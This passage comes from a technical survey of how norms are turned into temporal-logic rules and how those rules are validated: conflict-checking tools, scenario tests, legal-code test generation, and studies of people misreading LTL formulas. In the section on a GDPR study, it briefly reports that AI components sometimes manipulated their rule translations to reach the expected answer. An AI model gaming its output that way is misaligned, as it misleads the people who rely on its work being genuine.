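The printed concern is identical to the trigger of r5, so a rule set can exclude it only if r5 never comes into force. An author trying to repair the rules could do this by adding r8. The program would then report that the concern can no longer arise, but dressed users could no longer get their curtains opened and nothing would protect the underdressed ones. Checking for conflicts would reveal the problem with r8, but not that the concern itself was backwards. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) recommends resolving conflicts before testing concerns, because a conflict can hide a concern.

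The preprint's definition of redundancy is also missing a negation. As worded, a rule is redundant if removing it "does increase" the behaviours allowed, but the formula next to it gives the correct condition, so a reader can find the error by comparing the two. The privacy concern, however, has only the label "privacy concern" beside it, so a reader has to work out what the label should mean.

### Nine systems and 233 rules

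An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules. All were co-authors of the paper, but Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the co-authors who developed the tool. For each system, one or two people with technical training worked with one to four without it. They wrote the rules, then met to review them by hand and agree on them. The developers presented the program's results only after this review, in one joint session per system. In that session, the rule writers classified each finding as relevant or spurious and used the diagnoses to fix the relevant problems.

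| System | Purpose | Rules | "Unless" clauses | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Relevant concerns | Spurious concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Assists elderly and disabled people | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ASPEN | Diagnoses and treats diseased trees | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoCar | Gives priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| BSN | Monitors patients for emergencies | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
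| DressAssist | Helps people get dressed | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| CSI-Cobot | Makes factory robots safe to work with | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| DAISY | Guides patients through emergency triage | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| DPA | Checks data processing agreements | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| SafeSCAD | Keeps drivers attentive | 28 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 38 | 6 |

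The program also found two cases of restrictiveness, both in SafeSCAD, where the rules prevented the system from achieving two of its main purposes. It found no vacuous conflicts, which Feng and colleagues attributed to the manual review. Each analysis took less than a minute.

The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence that people need the program. Each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 measures in use. The people who wrote the rules had read them carefully without catching any of these conflicts. None of the eight redundancies was intentional.

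The 38 insufficiencies make up more than half of the relevant findings, but they are harder to interpret because their number depends on which concerns the participants had in mind. The tables list the concerns that the rules failed to exclude, but not how many they did exclude. Deciding whether a concern was relevant also took discussion. In one case, the participants debated whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. The six spurious concerns came from descriptions that were too general.

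The participants repaired the rule sets mostly by adding rules. They added 52, refined 20, deleted 9 and merged 6. AutoCar, which began with 19 rules, gained 20. The participants classified one problem in SafeSCAD as too complex to resolve.

The study's totals don't match. Feng and colleagues give 62 issues in their abstract, in both the preprint and the conference programme. The relevant findings by type add up to 68, and the table of repairs adds up to 63, with four fewer for AutoCar and one fewer for DressAssist than the findings by type. Kolyakov and colleagues later gave 40 for the same number of rules. The figure of 62 may come from subtracting the six spurious concerns from 68, which already excluded them, but neither paper explains the differences. The figures by type are safer to cite because they match in the text and the table.

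The study shows that professionals without training in logic can understand a diagnosis of rules they helped to write, and can change the rules in response. It can't show how much the program helped, because no comparison group spent the same time looking for problems without it. Nobody planted errors in the rules, so the number of faults that everyone missed is unknown. The participants also knew already what each rule was supposed to mean, whereas an outside reviewer has to work that out from a formula someone else wrote. Later studies of lawyers and ethicists examine that task. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' feedback might be biased, and leave a controlled study to future work.

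The participants said they would rather have skipped the manual review and gone straight to the program, which would have saved them at least ten hours. That seems risky, because the manual review was the only stage where someone could notice a rule that was consistent with all the others but wrong, such as the curtain rule with its condition reversed.

### What the solver does not know about words

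Suppose one rule requires a device to mute notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees the clash at once, but the solver processes the names only as symbols, so it allows both events to happen together. In their study of language models, Feng and colleagues call the missing facts "relations". They asked GPT-4 to suggest relations based on the names in the rules, for example that muting and warning can't happen at the same time, or that "user" and "patient" mean the same person in a hospital. A program removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged the rest.

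GPT-4 suggested 103 relations for the nine existing rule sets, and a majority of the experts accepted 53 of them. Of its 25 suggestions for AutoCar, 19 were wrong. Reviewing a system's list took between 4 and 30 minutes, which was reasonable given the results. With the accepted relations added, the program found 13 more problems (seven redundancies and six vacuous conflicts), all of which the experts considered relevant. The earlier check had correctly found no vacuous conflicts among the symbols alone, but it missed the ones that depend on what people understand the rules to mean.

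Five of the six vacuous conflicts were in the rules for DAISY, the triage robot. Feng and colleagues give the rule `when MeetingUser then ExamineState` as an example. Since a missing time limit counts as zero, the rule requires the robot to examine the patient at the instant they meet. When the program is given the fact that the two events can't coincide, it reports that no trace can trigger the rule. They suggest repairing the rule by adding "within 10 minutes". The people who wrote the rule almost certainly didn't mean the same instant, and they could have reread it many times without noticing the problem, because the zero does not appear in the text.

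The same paper compares three ways of writing rules for two systems, a phone app that tracks lung disease and a robot that helps people with dementia. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote 19 rules for the app without guidance, and the program found no conflicts or redundancies among them. A lawyer and a doctor worked systematically through the robot's capabilities and wrote 57 rules, too many to check by hand. With GPT-4's relations added, the program found 22 vacuous conflicts, 2 situational conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped systems and used the whole method, including the program. They ended with 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot, and had resolved every problem the program reported. The whole method took at least twice as long as writing rules systematically without the program.

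This experiment had only two pairs of people, so it can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the system or the pair. The participants were again co-authors. The results do suggest that a pair who cover every capability write more rules than they can check. The set of 19 rules with no conflicts is not obviously better than the set of 57 with many, because it covered less of what the app could do.

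### Shorter diagnoses and a small timing test

Kolyakov and colleagues redesigned the tool after users criticized it. The old version's traces listed every measure at every moment, about 25 on average, though only a few mattered. It also didn't point out typing errors or undefined events, so users had to guess why it rejected a rule. The new version checks the text as the author writes it. For a situational conflict, it shows only the measures that appear in the conflicting rules. For a concern, it lists the existing rules that mention the same events.

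A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each used the old diagnoses on two of the systems and the new ones on two others. With the new diagnoses, the average time to resolve a situational conflict fell from about 3.7 to 2.1, presumably in minutes, and the average time to resolve an insufficiency fell from about 5.0 to 2.4. All four were faster with the new diagnoses.

With only four people, individual differences matter a lot. On ALMI's situational conflict, the doctor took 1.5 with the old diagnosis, less than either of the two people with the new one. Kolyakov and colleagues also credit part of the improvement to autocomplete. They recorded how long each repair took, but not whether the repaired rules were correct.

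The list of related rules helped when it was short. It had three entries for BSN but nine for ASPEN, and reading those nine was hardly better than reading the whole rule set. The paper also prints the curtain rule with a limit of 30 seconds instead of the 30 minutes given in 2024. Either number might be intended, and the solver would accept both.

Other work has adapted the approach for people outside the original group. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding* (2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses language models to give plain-language explanations of inconsistencies between SLEEC rules, and summarizes its use in two case studies with non-technical participants. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses LEGOS-SLEEC as one step in turning human values into rules. In its example, a system is monitoring a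 patient's vital signs outdoors when a new consent setting takes effect that permits only partial tracking. One rule then forbids the monitoring while another requires it. The diagnosis identifies the two rules and links them to the values behind them, but someone still has to decide whether consent or monitoring takes priority.

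## Testing formulas against scenarios

A scenario test compares a formula with a person's judgment, so it can find a rule that fits in with the rest but reverses the norm. Checks that only compare rules with one another can't find such a rule. The tester describes a concrete case, an expert in the norm decides what should happen, and a program evaluates the formula on the same case. If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. The fault is often in the formula, but the expert may have forgotten a clause, or the description may have left out a fact that matters.

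The expert never has to read the formula. A nurse who can't understand `G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open)` can still judge whether a robot behaved properly on a particular morning. Nobody can write down all of N, the set of acceptable traces, but people who know the norm can usually tell whether a particular trace belongs to it. Feng and colleagues' concerns work similarly, except that each describes a kind of behaviour rather than a single case.

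### Choosing the cases

Picking cases at random works badly. If a formula gives the wrong answer in one case out of a thousand, it has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred random tests. Testers therefore look for cases where mistakes are likely to show.

Boundary values are one good source of scenarios. A robot that opens the curtain after 12 minutes satisfies both "within 30 minutes" and "in less than 30 minutes", so only an opening at exactly 30 minutes distinguishes them. An opening at 31 minutes would also expose a limit mistakenly entered as 30 hours.

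Scenarios should also test exceptions. Testing the full nursing-home rule requires at least one request from a dressed user, one from an undressed user who is calm, and one from an undressed user who is highly distressed. Cases that differ in only one fact make it easier to find the clause responsible for a mismatch. Testers should also try cases where two exceptions apply at once, or where a condition changes between the request and the deadline.

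If there are two candidate formulas, a program can find the most useful cases by searching for traces on which they disagree.

### A trace that separates two curtain formulas

Suppose that two engineers translate the curtain rule separately. The first writes the correct pair, which we can call φ:

`G((request ∧ ¬underdressed) → F≤30 open) ∧ G(underdressed → ¬open)`

The second writes version 4, with the condition reversed, which we can call ψ:

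`G((request ∧ underdressed) → F≤30 open)`

A distinguishing trace makes one formula true and the other false, so the program looks for a trace that satisfies:

`(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)`

This is an ordinary satisfiability check. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent and no test can separate them.

To satisfy the left half, φ ∧ ¬ψ, a trace must satisfy φ and violate version 4. The negation of version 4 is `F(request ∧ underdressed ∧ G≤30 ¬open)`, so the trace must include a moment when an underdressed user asks and the curtain then stays shut for 30 minutes. In the simplest example, a user asks at 9:00 while underdressed, stays underdressed for the next half hour and makes no other request, and the robot does nothing.

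In this trace, the first part of φ is true because no dressed user asks. The second part is true because the curtain never opens. Version 4 is false because its trigger occurs at 9:00 and the curtain is still shut at 9:30. The tester asks the nurse whether the robot behaved properly. She says yes, which rules out version 4.

The next table adds three more traces, along with version 3, which has the correct first formula but lacks the prohibition.

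| What happens | Nurse's verdict | Correct pair | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dressed user asks. The robot opens the curtain 12 minutes later. | Acceptable | True | True | True |
| An underdressed user asks and stays underdressed. The curtain stays shut. | Acceptable | True | True | **False** |
| A dressed user asks and stays dressed. The curtain stays shut for an hour. | Unacceptable | False | False | **True** |
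| An underdressed user asks. The robot opens the curtain while she is still underdressed. | Unacceptable | False | **True** | **True** |

All three formulas pass the first trace, which is probably the first test anyone would think of. Version 3 passes the first three tests and fails only the last. A verdict on a distinguishing trace always rules out one of the two candidate formulas, but the other can still be wrong.

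The search also depends on having a second candidate with different mistakes. If both engineers reverse the condition, the program reports that their formulas are equivalent. A program can produce extra candidates by making small changes to a formula, such as deleting a ¬ or replacing ≤ with <. For each altered version, the expert then judges a trace that separates it from the original.

### Tests for tax and benefits law

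Lawmakers often write tax and benefits rules as a general rule with exceptions, like the curtain rule with its "unless". Catala is a programming language for such laws, in which programmers put the code for each article directly below its text. For their paper *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko interviewed lawyers and programmers at a large French administration that relied on test cases written by its lawyers. Tight budgets limited the number and quality of these tests.

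They also used Catala to write a program for French family benefits and found no differences between its results and those of the official online simulator. But when they read the simulator's code, they found that it wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in the overseas territories. The maintainers fixed the error after hearing about it. A test with a high-earning, single-child family in one of these territories would have exposed the error, but evidently nobody had tried one.

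*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) automates the search for test cases. The tool runs a Catala program on an initial input and records each condition the program evaluates. It then reverses the last condition, uses a solver to find input that satisfies the new list, and runs the program again. It repeats this until it has tried every path it can find.

Their example is an invented income tax of 20%, with a reduced rate of 10% for low incomes and 15% for households with three or more children. The tool generates four cases:

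| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | Tax of $0, at the 10% rate |
| $0 | 3 | Conflict: both exceptions apply |
| $10,000.01 | 2 | Tax of $2,000, at the 20% rate |
| $10,000.01 | 3 | Tax of $1,500, at the 15% rate |

The second case exposes a real gap in the invented law, which doesn't specify the rate for a large family with a low income. Goutagny and colleagues leave that decision to lawyers, who might choose 10% on the principle that ambiguities should favour the citizen.

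The example also contains an error that the four cases miss. Article 3 gives the 10% rate to people who earn "less than $10,000", but the code gives it to anyone who earns $10,000 or less. Someone with no children who earns exactly $10,000 owes $2,000 under the article and $1,000 under the code. This is probably a slip in a teaching example, since the paper's prose describes the limit as "no more than $10,000". But an income of $10,000 follows the same path through the code as an income of $0, so the tool can cover every path without testing the boundary, and boundary values need separate tests.

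Amounts like $10,000.01 are awkward for lawyers to check by hand, so the tool replaces them with round numbers where it can. In a restricted version of the French housing benefits, it used multiples of 100 in 87% of 17,435 tests. However, this replacement can move a test further from the boundary.

Goutagny and colleagues then ran the tool on the full rules for rental housing benefits. It generated 186,390 tests in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict, which concerns people who share a rented bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand and asked the authorities about it. The authorities considered the situation unlikely and gave no ruling, so there is no correct answer to test this case against.

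The tool was tested on 20 faulty versions of the restricted program, made by removing exceptions, duplicating an exception or reversing a condition. Each change was checked by hand to confirm that it had caused a problem. The tool found all 20 faults, in 0.55 seconds on average. But these faults all lead to a conflict or to a case with no applicable rule, both of which the program itself reports as errors. Changing a figure from 15% to 16% would have made the program calculate the wrong tax without any warning.

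Only someone who works out the right answer separately can find that kind of mistake. Checking all 186,390 tests this way would take over 15,000 hours at five minutes each. Some tests also describe impossible cases, such as a household in an overseas territory and in housing zone 3, because all these territories are apparently in zone 2. Lawyers can identify the impossible combinations so that programmers can exclude them.

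Once an expert has settled the answer to a test, programmers can rerun the test after every change to the rules. Legalese's *Test your rules*, part of the documentation for the rule language L4, shows how to keep tests in the same file as the rules and how to simulate obligations over time. When a legislature amends a law, though, someone has to decide which of the old answers have changed.

### GenEth's ethical Turing test

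*GenEth* (Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, 2014) reports a similar test in ethics. GenEth is a program that learns ethical principles from cases ethicists have already judged. Each case compares two actions, with numbers for how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm. The program looks for a principle, expressed as conditions on these numbers, that selects the action the ethicists preferred.

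To evaluate the principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains and compared their choices with the program's. They called this an ethical Turing test. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, but even if this person agreed with the program every time, the other four agreed in at least 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

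This is a good result for a small test, but some questions came from the program's training cases, where agreement is less surprising. The 17 disagreements are also hard to interpret. When ethicists choose different answers to the same question, no program can match them all, so the 88% average reflects both the program's mistakes and disputes among the experts. Choosing the same action also doesn't mean endorsing the same principle, since two principles can give the same answers to all 28 questions and still differ on another case.

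### Scenarios and rules written by language models

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (April 2026) used language models to produce both the rules and the scenarios for the EU's data protection law. For each article, one AI component wrote a story of 200 to 300 words that ended in a yes-or-no legal question. It also translated the article into a rule with conditions and exceptions, and listed the relevant facts from the story. An ordinary program then applied the rule to the facts to get an answer.

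Four other AI components scored the story, the form of the rule, the logic and the law from 0 to 100. A sample passed if its average score was above 70, so one with three scores of 90 and a legal score of 20 would have passed. If a sample failed, the first component tried again using the other components' comments.

After 400 samples had passed, six human annotators selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed their decisions. The bad cases included these:

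| Case | What the AI components produced | What the human reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| An employer wants detailed medical data from the outside health service that examines its workers. | A rule that permits this, because the health service may lawfully process the data. | The exception for health professionals does not extend to the employer's personnel department. |
| A customer of an online pharmacy leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. | Facts that describe the marketing as necessary and compatible with her rights. | The story contradicts these facts. |
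| A user asks a fitness company to transfer her data to a competitor. | A rule under which she has no right to this until the company has verified her identity. | Verification can delay the transfer, but it doesn't determine whether she has the right. |
| A company plans to tick the advertising box in advance and make consent harder to withdraw. | Facts that describe the company's existing, lawful design. | The question was about the planned changes. The recorded answer, "no", was right, but the facts did not support it. |

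The rules for the employer and the fitness company are consistent and a program can run them, so automatic checks of the logic would find nothing wrong. The pharmacy and advertising cases show that a test can also fail because of the facts, even when the rule is sound. In the advertising case, a tester who compared only the final answers would have missed the problem. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the AI components sometimes manipulated the translation to get the expected answer. When that answer was "no", for example, a component might list no facts, so that the rule's conditions could not hold.

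The reviewers found the translations most reliable for articles with explicit conditions, such as the right to transfer data. The components did worse with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to act. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the 120 cases were good or bad. Even a count would not have given an error rate for AI translations, because the AI components and the annotators had already removed many weaker samples. Each annotator also reviewed a different set, so the study can't measure how often they would have agreed.

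### Testing company policies with Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that lets companies run this kind of test on their own policies. It compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as the leave rules in a staff handbook. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads the policy document, and the software extracts variables and logical rules from it. The software also produces a "fidelity report" that scores coverage and accuracy and links each rule to the statements it came from.

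The customer then tests the rules, and AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with scenarios that the software generates. Each scenario is a combination of values that the rules allow, and the software shows the ones most likely to be wrong first. In the manual's example, employees need to work full time and have at least 12 months of service to get parental leave. A scenario might show:

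`isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 3, eligibleForParentalLeave = true`

A personnel manager can see that this is wrong without knowing any logic. She gives it a thumbs down and explains in ordinary English that employees need 12 months. The software proposes a change to the rules, which she can review and accept. If a scenario is realistic, she gives it a thumbs up and the software saves it as a test for later versions.

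These scenarios work well for finding rules that allow too much. They work less well for finding rules that forbid too much, because the software generates only situations that the rules permit. If a mistaken rule makes "part-time and eligible" impossible, no scenario will show an eligible part-time employee. The manager might see a scenario in which a part-time employee is ineligible, but she would have to recognize that as a mistake.

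The second kind of test starts with a question and an answer. For example, an employee with two years of full-time service asks about parental leave, the chatbot replies that she is eligible, and the tester expects the result "valid". This also tests the translation from English. If the software records "2 years" as 2 months, the test fails even though the rule is correct, so the manual advises users to check the translation before changing the rules.

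Even a "valid" result covers only the facts for which the policy has variables. AWS gives the example of a student who says he can hand in his homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The software might accept this if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The product only reports its findings, and the customer's application determines how to act on them, including whether to block an answer.

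AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models. This is the vendor's own figure, and it is a maximum, not an average. It measures how well the product judges chatbots' answers, not how often the extracted rules match the customer's document. These can differ because an answer can agree with a rule that misstates the document.

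### Missing cases, disputed answers and shared mistakes

A company that promises to delete customers' credit card details after a purchase can test the promise by making a purchase and checking its database. Hassan and Logrippo point out that the details may still be in another database, or that the company may delete them in the tested case but not in others. Generating thousands of cases from the coded rules doesn't fully solve this. If Colorado's programmers left out the exception for cancer patients, their code had no path for it, so a tool like CUTECat would not have created a test for it. Testers therefore also need cases taken directly from the text of the norm, including at least one for each exception.

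Sometimes experts disagree about the right answer. Suppose a dressed user asks for the curtain at 9:00, undresses at 9:05 and stays undressed, and the robot keeps the curtain shut until 9:40. One nurse might approve because this protected the user's privacy. Another might say that the user wanted daylight and the robot should have asked her again. If the tester records only the majority's verdict, the right answer will seem settled. A better method is to give the case to several people separately and, if they disagree, let the people who wrote the norm decide what they want. Discarding ambiguous cases makes testing easier, but it removes the ones most likely to show that the norm is unclear.

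A test also cannot catch a mistake in the formula if the expected answer contains the same mistake. In the Robodebt scheme, a tester who calculated the expected debts from averaged income would have seen the program pass every time. The same can happen when one engineer or one language model writes both the formula and the tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announces that its software can write question-and-answer tests for customers. This saves work, but if the software misinterprets the policy, its tests may repeat the error.

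The best protection is for someone who has not seen the formula to write down the expected answers, using only the norm and the facts of each case. Generated scenarios like the one about parental leave make this harder, because they already include a value for eligibility. A manager who sees `eligibleForParentalLeave = true` may accept it out of habit, as Colorado's county workers often accepted the computer's decisions. A colleague could hide that value until the manager has worked out the answer herself.

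## Experiments on how well people read temporal formulas

With scenario tests, the nurse never has to read the formula, but many researchers who write about robots and learning software expect somebody to read it, and they count this as an advantage of logic over neural networks. For *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched a database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people can understand formal specifications. Only three cited any social science to support their methods, and none had asked anyone other than its own authors to interpret a specification.

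### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing experiment with 62 adults. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Each participant saw maps of a game played on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red agent. The red agents never moved, and some maps had none.

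With each map came a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but adds time limits and numerical quantities such as positions. The specification limited the routes that blue could take. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because blue wins on every route that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no route satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

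A simplified specification shows how the third case can arise. An agent that starts at home can satisfy `F flag ∧ F home` by walking to the flag and staying there, because it satisfies `F home` before it moves. Yet the formula seems to require blue to fetch the flag and come home. The specification also doesn't mention red agents.

The winning routes correspond to N, the set of acceptable traces. A valid specification allows only traces in N, and a specification that lets blue lose is underspecified. Participants didn't have to look for the opposite fault, ruling out some winning routes, unless the specification ruled out every route.

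Participants first studied the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned a fixed $5 plus 67 cents for every correct answer, and the best scorer earned a further $25. The specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols) and came in three formats: the raw formula, indented English text, and a decision tree.

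On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than picking one of the three answers at random, which would have scored about 33%, but worse than answering "valid" every time. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50% (my calculation, not the paper's).

Participants didn't judge specifications significantly more accurately in either format, though they tended to prefer the English text, and several commented that it was closer to natural language. Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem, because the English text replaced them all with words. Whether better text would help is a separate question. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although accuracy fell slightly as they increased. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect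 of format, length or nesting.

The 45% also reflects more than reading ability. Participants had to understand the specification, remember the rules of the game, and search the map for a route on which blue would lose. Someone who understood every word could still overlook the route, and the experiment can't separate failures to understand the specification from failures to find the route. Reviewers of norms need both skills, however, because understanding the curtain rule helps little if they never think of the underdressed user.

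### The bias towards "valid"

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both differences were large. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.82 for the valid specifications and −1.12 for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this tendency to approve specifications an affirmation bias.

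This pattern is worrying for anyone who wants people to validate norms. A program can detect a specification that no trace satisfies, but a human reviewer has to notice when a formula allows something unacceptable, and the participants did worst at this.

Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning route. A reviewer with the same habit would imagine a dressed user asking for daylight, see that version 3 of the curtain rule requires the robot to open the curtain, and approve the rule even though it has no prohibition. Psychologists have also found that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones and tend to avoid the extra effort.

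Part of the gap may come from the experiment's design. Participants could choose one "valid" answer or two "invalid" answers that gave different reasons, so someone who correctly saw that a specification was faulty could still choose the wrong reason. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between valid and invalid, and tossed it again to pick the reason, would get 50% of the valid specifications right but only 25% of the invalid ones.

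That explanation is incomplete, because the bias also appears in data with only two possible answers. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the LTL study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, in which people decided whether a trace satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall, but they had more trouble when the trace did not satisfy the formula. In one round, their correct answers to such questions did not significantly outnumber the wrong ones. Experiments in the 1990s found a similar bias with another notation, Z.

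Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly. Siu and colleagues checked participants' self-rated familiarity against their written explanations and lowered some ratings, because a few participants had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After this correction, 13 of the 62 participants qualified as familiar.

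These 13 experts were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The other 49 participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference (d = 0.12) was too small to be useful in practice. A project manager therefore couldn't have told correct approvals from mistaken ones by asking the reviewers how sure they were. Thirteen is a small sample, and Siu and colleagues add that experts often work with formulas without checking them by hand, so this group may have had little practice at the task.

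### Misreadings of "always", "eventually" and "until"

The capture-the-flag experiment shows how often people failed but provides little evidence about which parts of a formula misled them. The study that Greenman and colleagues ran between 2020 and 2022 is more useful for this. It began after two of them heard a roboticist introduce LTL at a research talk. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience spotted it.

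The study had four rounds. In the first, 90 students on a logic course at a US university answered questions and wrote new ones for each other, which brought out misunderstandings that experts might not have thought of. The researchers turned the most revealing questions into a test. They gave it to 57 students the next year, then gave parts of it to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and finally watched 11 students think aloud while taking a similar test. The tasks were to translate a formula into English, translate an English sentence into LTL, and decide whether a trace satisfies a formula. Most of the questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

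The table shows six of the misunderstandings, each with a trace on which the formula and the misreading differ in truth value. R means the red light is on, and B means the blue light is on.

| Formula | Misreading | Trace that exposes it | Formula | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `R` | Red is on at some point. | Red is off at the first step and on ever after. | False | True |
| `R → F B` | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. | Red is off at the first step and on at the second. Blue never comes on. | True | False |
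| `G(R → B)` | Whenever red is on, blue is on at the next step. | Red is on only at the first step, blue only at the second. | False | True |
| `R U B` | Red stays on until blue comes on, if it ever does. | Red is always on. Blue never comes on. | False | True |
| `R U B` | Red stays on until blue comes on, and then goes off. | Red is always on. Blue comes on at the third step. | True | False |
| `F(R ∧ X G ¬R)` | Red is on at exactly one step. | Red is on, off, on again, and then off for ever. | True | False |

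The first two formulas have no G, so they apply only to the first step. Leaving out G was the most common mistake when people wrote formulas, and it appeared in answers to every writing question. Without G, the curtain rule covers only a request made at the first step of the trace. If the robot starts up at 9:00 and a dressed user asks at 9:05, the formula doesn't require the robot to do anything.

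The third misreading is about timing. In English, "when the alarm sounds, call for help" gives the robot a moment to pick up the phone. In LTL, `G(alarm → call)` requires the call at the same step as the alarm. The rule that required the triage robot to examine patients at the instant it met them had the same fault, although the cause there was a missing time limit.

People misread LTL's "until" in two ways. A slide from a talk on *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `¬cookie U homework_done`, which a parent would probably read as "no cookie until the homework is done". LTL's "until" also requires that the second condition eventually happens, so a child who never does her homework breaks the rule even if she never touches a cookie. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud missed this requirement. Other people believed that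 the first condition must stop when the second begins. On that reading, the child has to eat a cookie the moment she finishes her homework, whereas the formula lets her choose whether to eat one.

The care home could easily write such a rule. "Keep the curtain shut until the user is dressed" becomes `¬open U dressed`, which requires the user to get dressed eventually. If she spends the day in her nightgown, the robot breaks the rule even if it keeps the curtain shut. A weaker "until" drops this requirement, but the author has to know that it exists.

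The last formula in the table misled experts too. The task was to express that the red light is on in exactly one state. Four of the researchers' answers assumed that "eventually" picks out the first time the light comes on. It can pick out any time, so the formula allows the light to come on repeatedly before it goes off for good. If a robot should remind a patient exactly once to take her medicine, the same formula would let it remind her many times. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. A correct version is `¬R U (R ∧ X G ¬R)`.

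Some people also overlooked the vacuous case. They described `G(R → (X ¬R ∧ X X R))` as a red light that blinks forever. The light does behave that way once it has come on, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. These readers seem to have pictured the trigger occurring and then described what followed. Greenman and colleagues suggest that the readers might have noticed the vacuous case if the question had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that does not.

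### Reading formulas and writing them

In every group, people made fewer mistakes when they read formulas than when they wrote them. The next table combines these figures with those from a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues. The first study doesn't give an overall error rate for matching traces, but in its second round 64 of the 513 answers, about 12%, showed signs of one of the misunderstandings.

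| Group | Wrong when matching a trace | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 US logic students | – | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | – | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US logic students thinking aloud | – | 24% | 47% |
| 31 US students who had only read a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| 22 UK students, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
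| 18 UK students, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the questions varied. The leading researchers at the symposium made more mistakes than the UK students, but they had about 15 minutes and no lecture on the subject, while the students had just had one. Even so, a third of the formulas the researchers wrote were wrong, and they were only translating sentences about coloured lights.

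Reviewers read formulas and don't write them, so the better results for reading seem encouraging for validation, but the scores may overstate how well people understood the formulas. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can translate `R U B` word by word into "red is on until blue is on". That translation is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether the person knows that blue has to come on. The researchers added the questions about traces partly for this reason. Reading a formula aloud correctly is even weaker evidence that a lawyer understands it than such a translation would be.

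The high error rate for writing formulas also affects review. If authors get a quarter or more of their formulas wrong, a reviewer who tends to approve will let many wrong formulas through.

Another option is to change the notation. Czepa and Zdun (2020) compared how well people understand temporal properties written in LTL, in a query language for event streams, and in property specification patterns, ready-made templates for common requirements such as "whenever this happens, that eventually follows". Greenman and colleagues knew of only one other such study when they wrote, and they observe that both studies compare languages and don't examine why learners struggle with LTL.

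The follow-up also examined traces that end. Standard LTL assumes that a trace never ends, but a monitor's log stops when somebody switches the robot off. Greenman and colleagues illustrate the advantage of finite traces with a philosopher and a bowl of ice cream. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, `G(wants → F eats)` is enough to express that when she wants the ice cream, she must eat it before it melts. With infinite traces, the formula also needs conditions specifying that the ice cream will melt, that it stays melted, and that eating it afterwards doesn't count.

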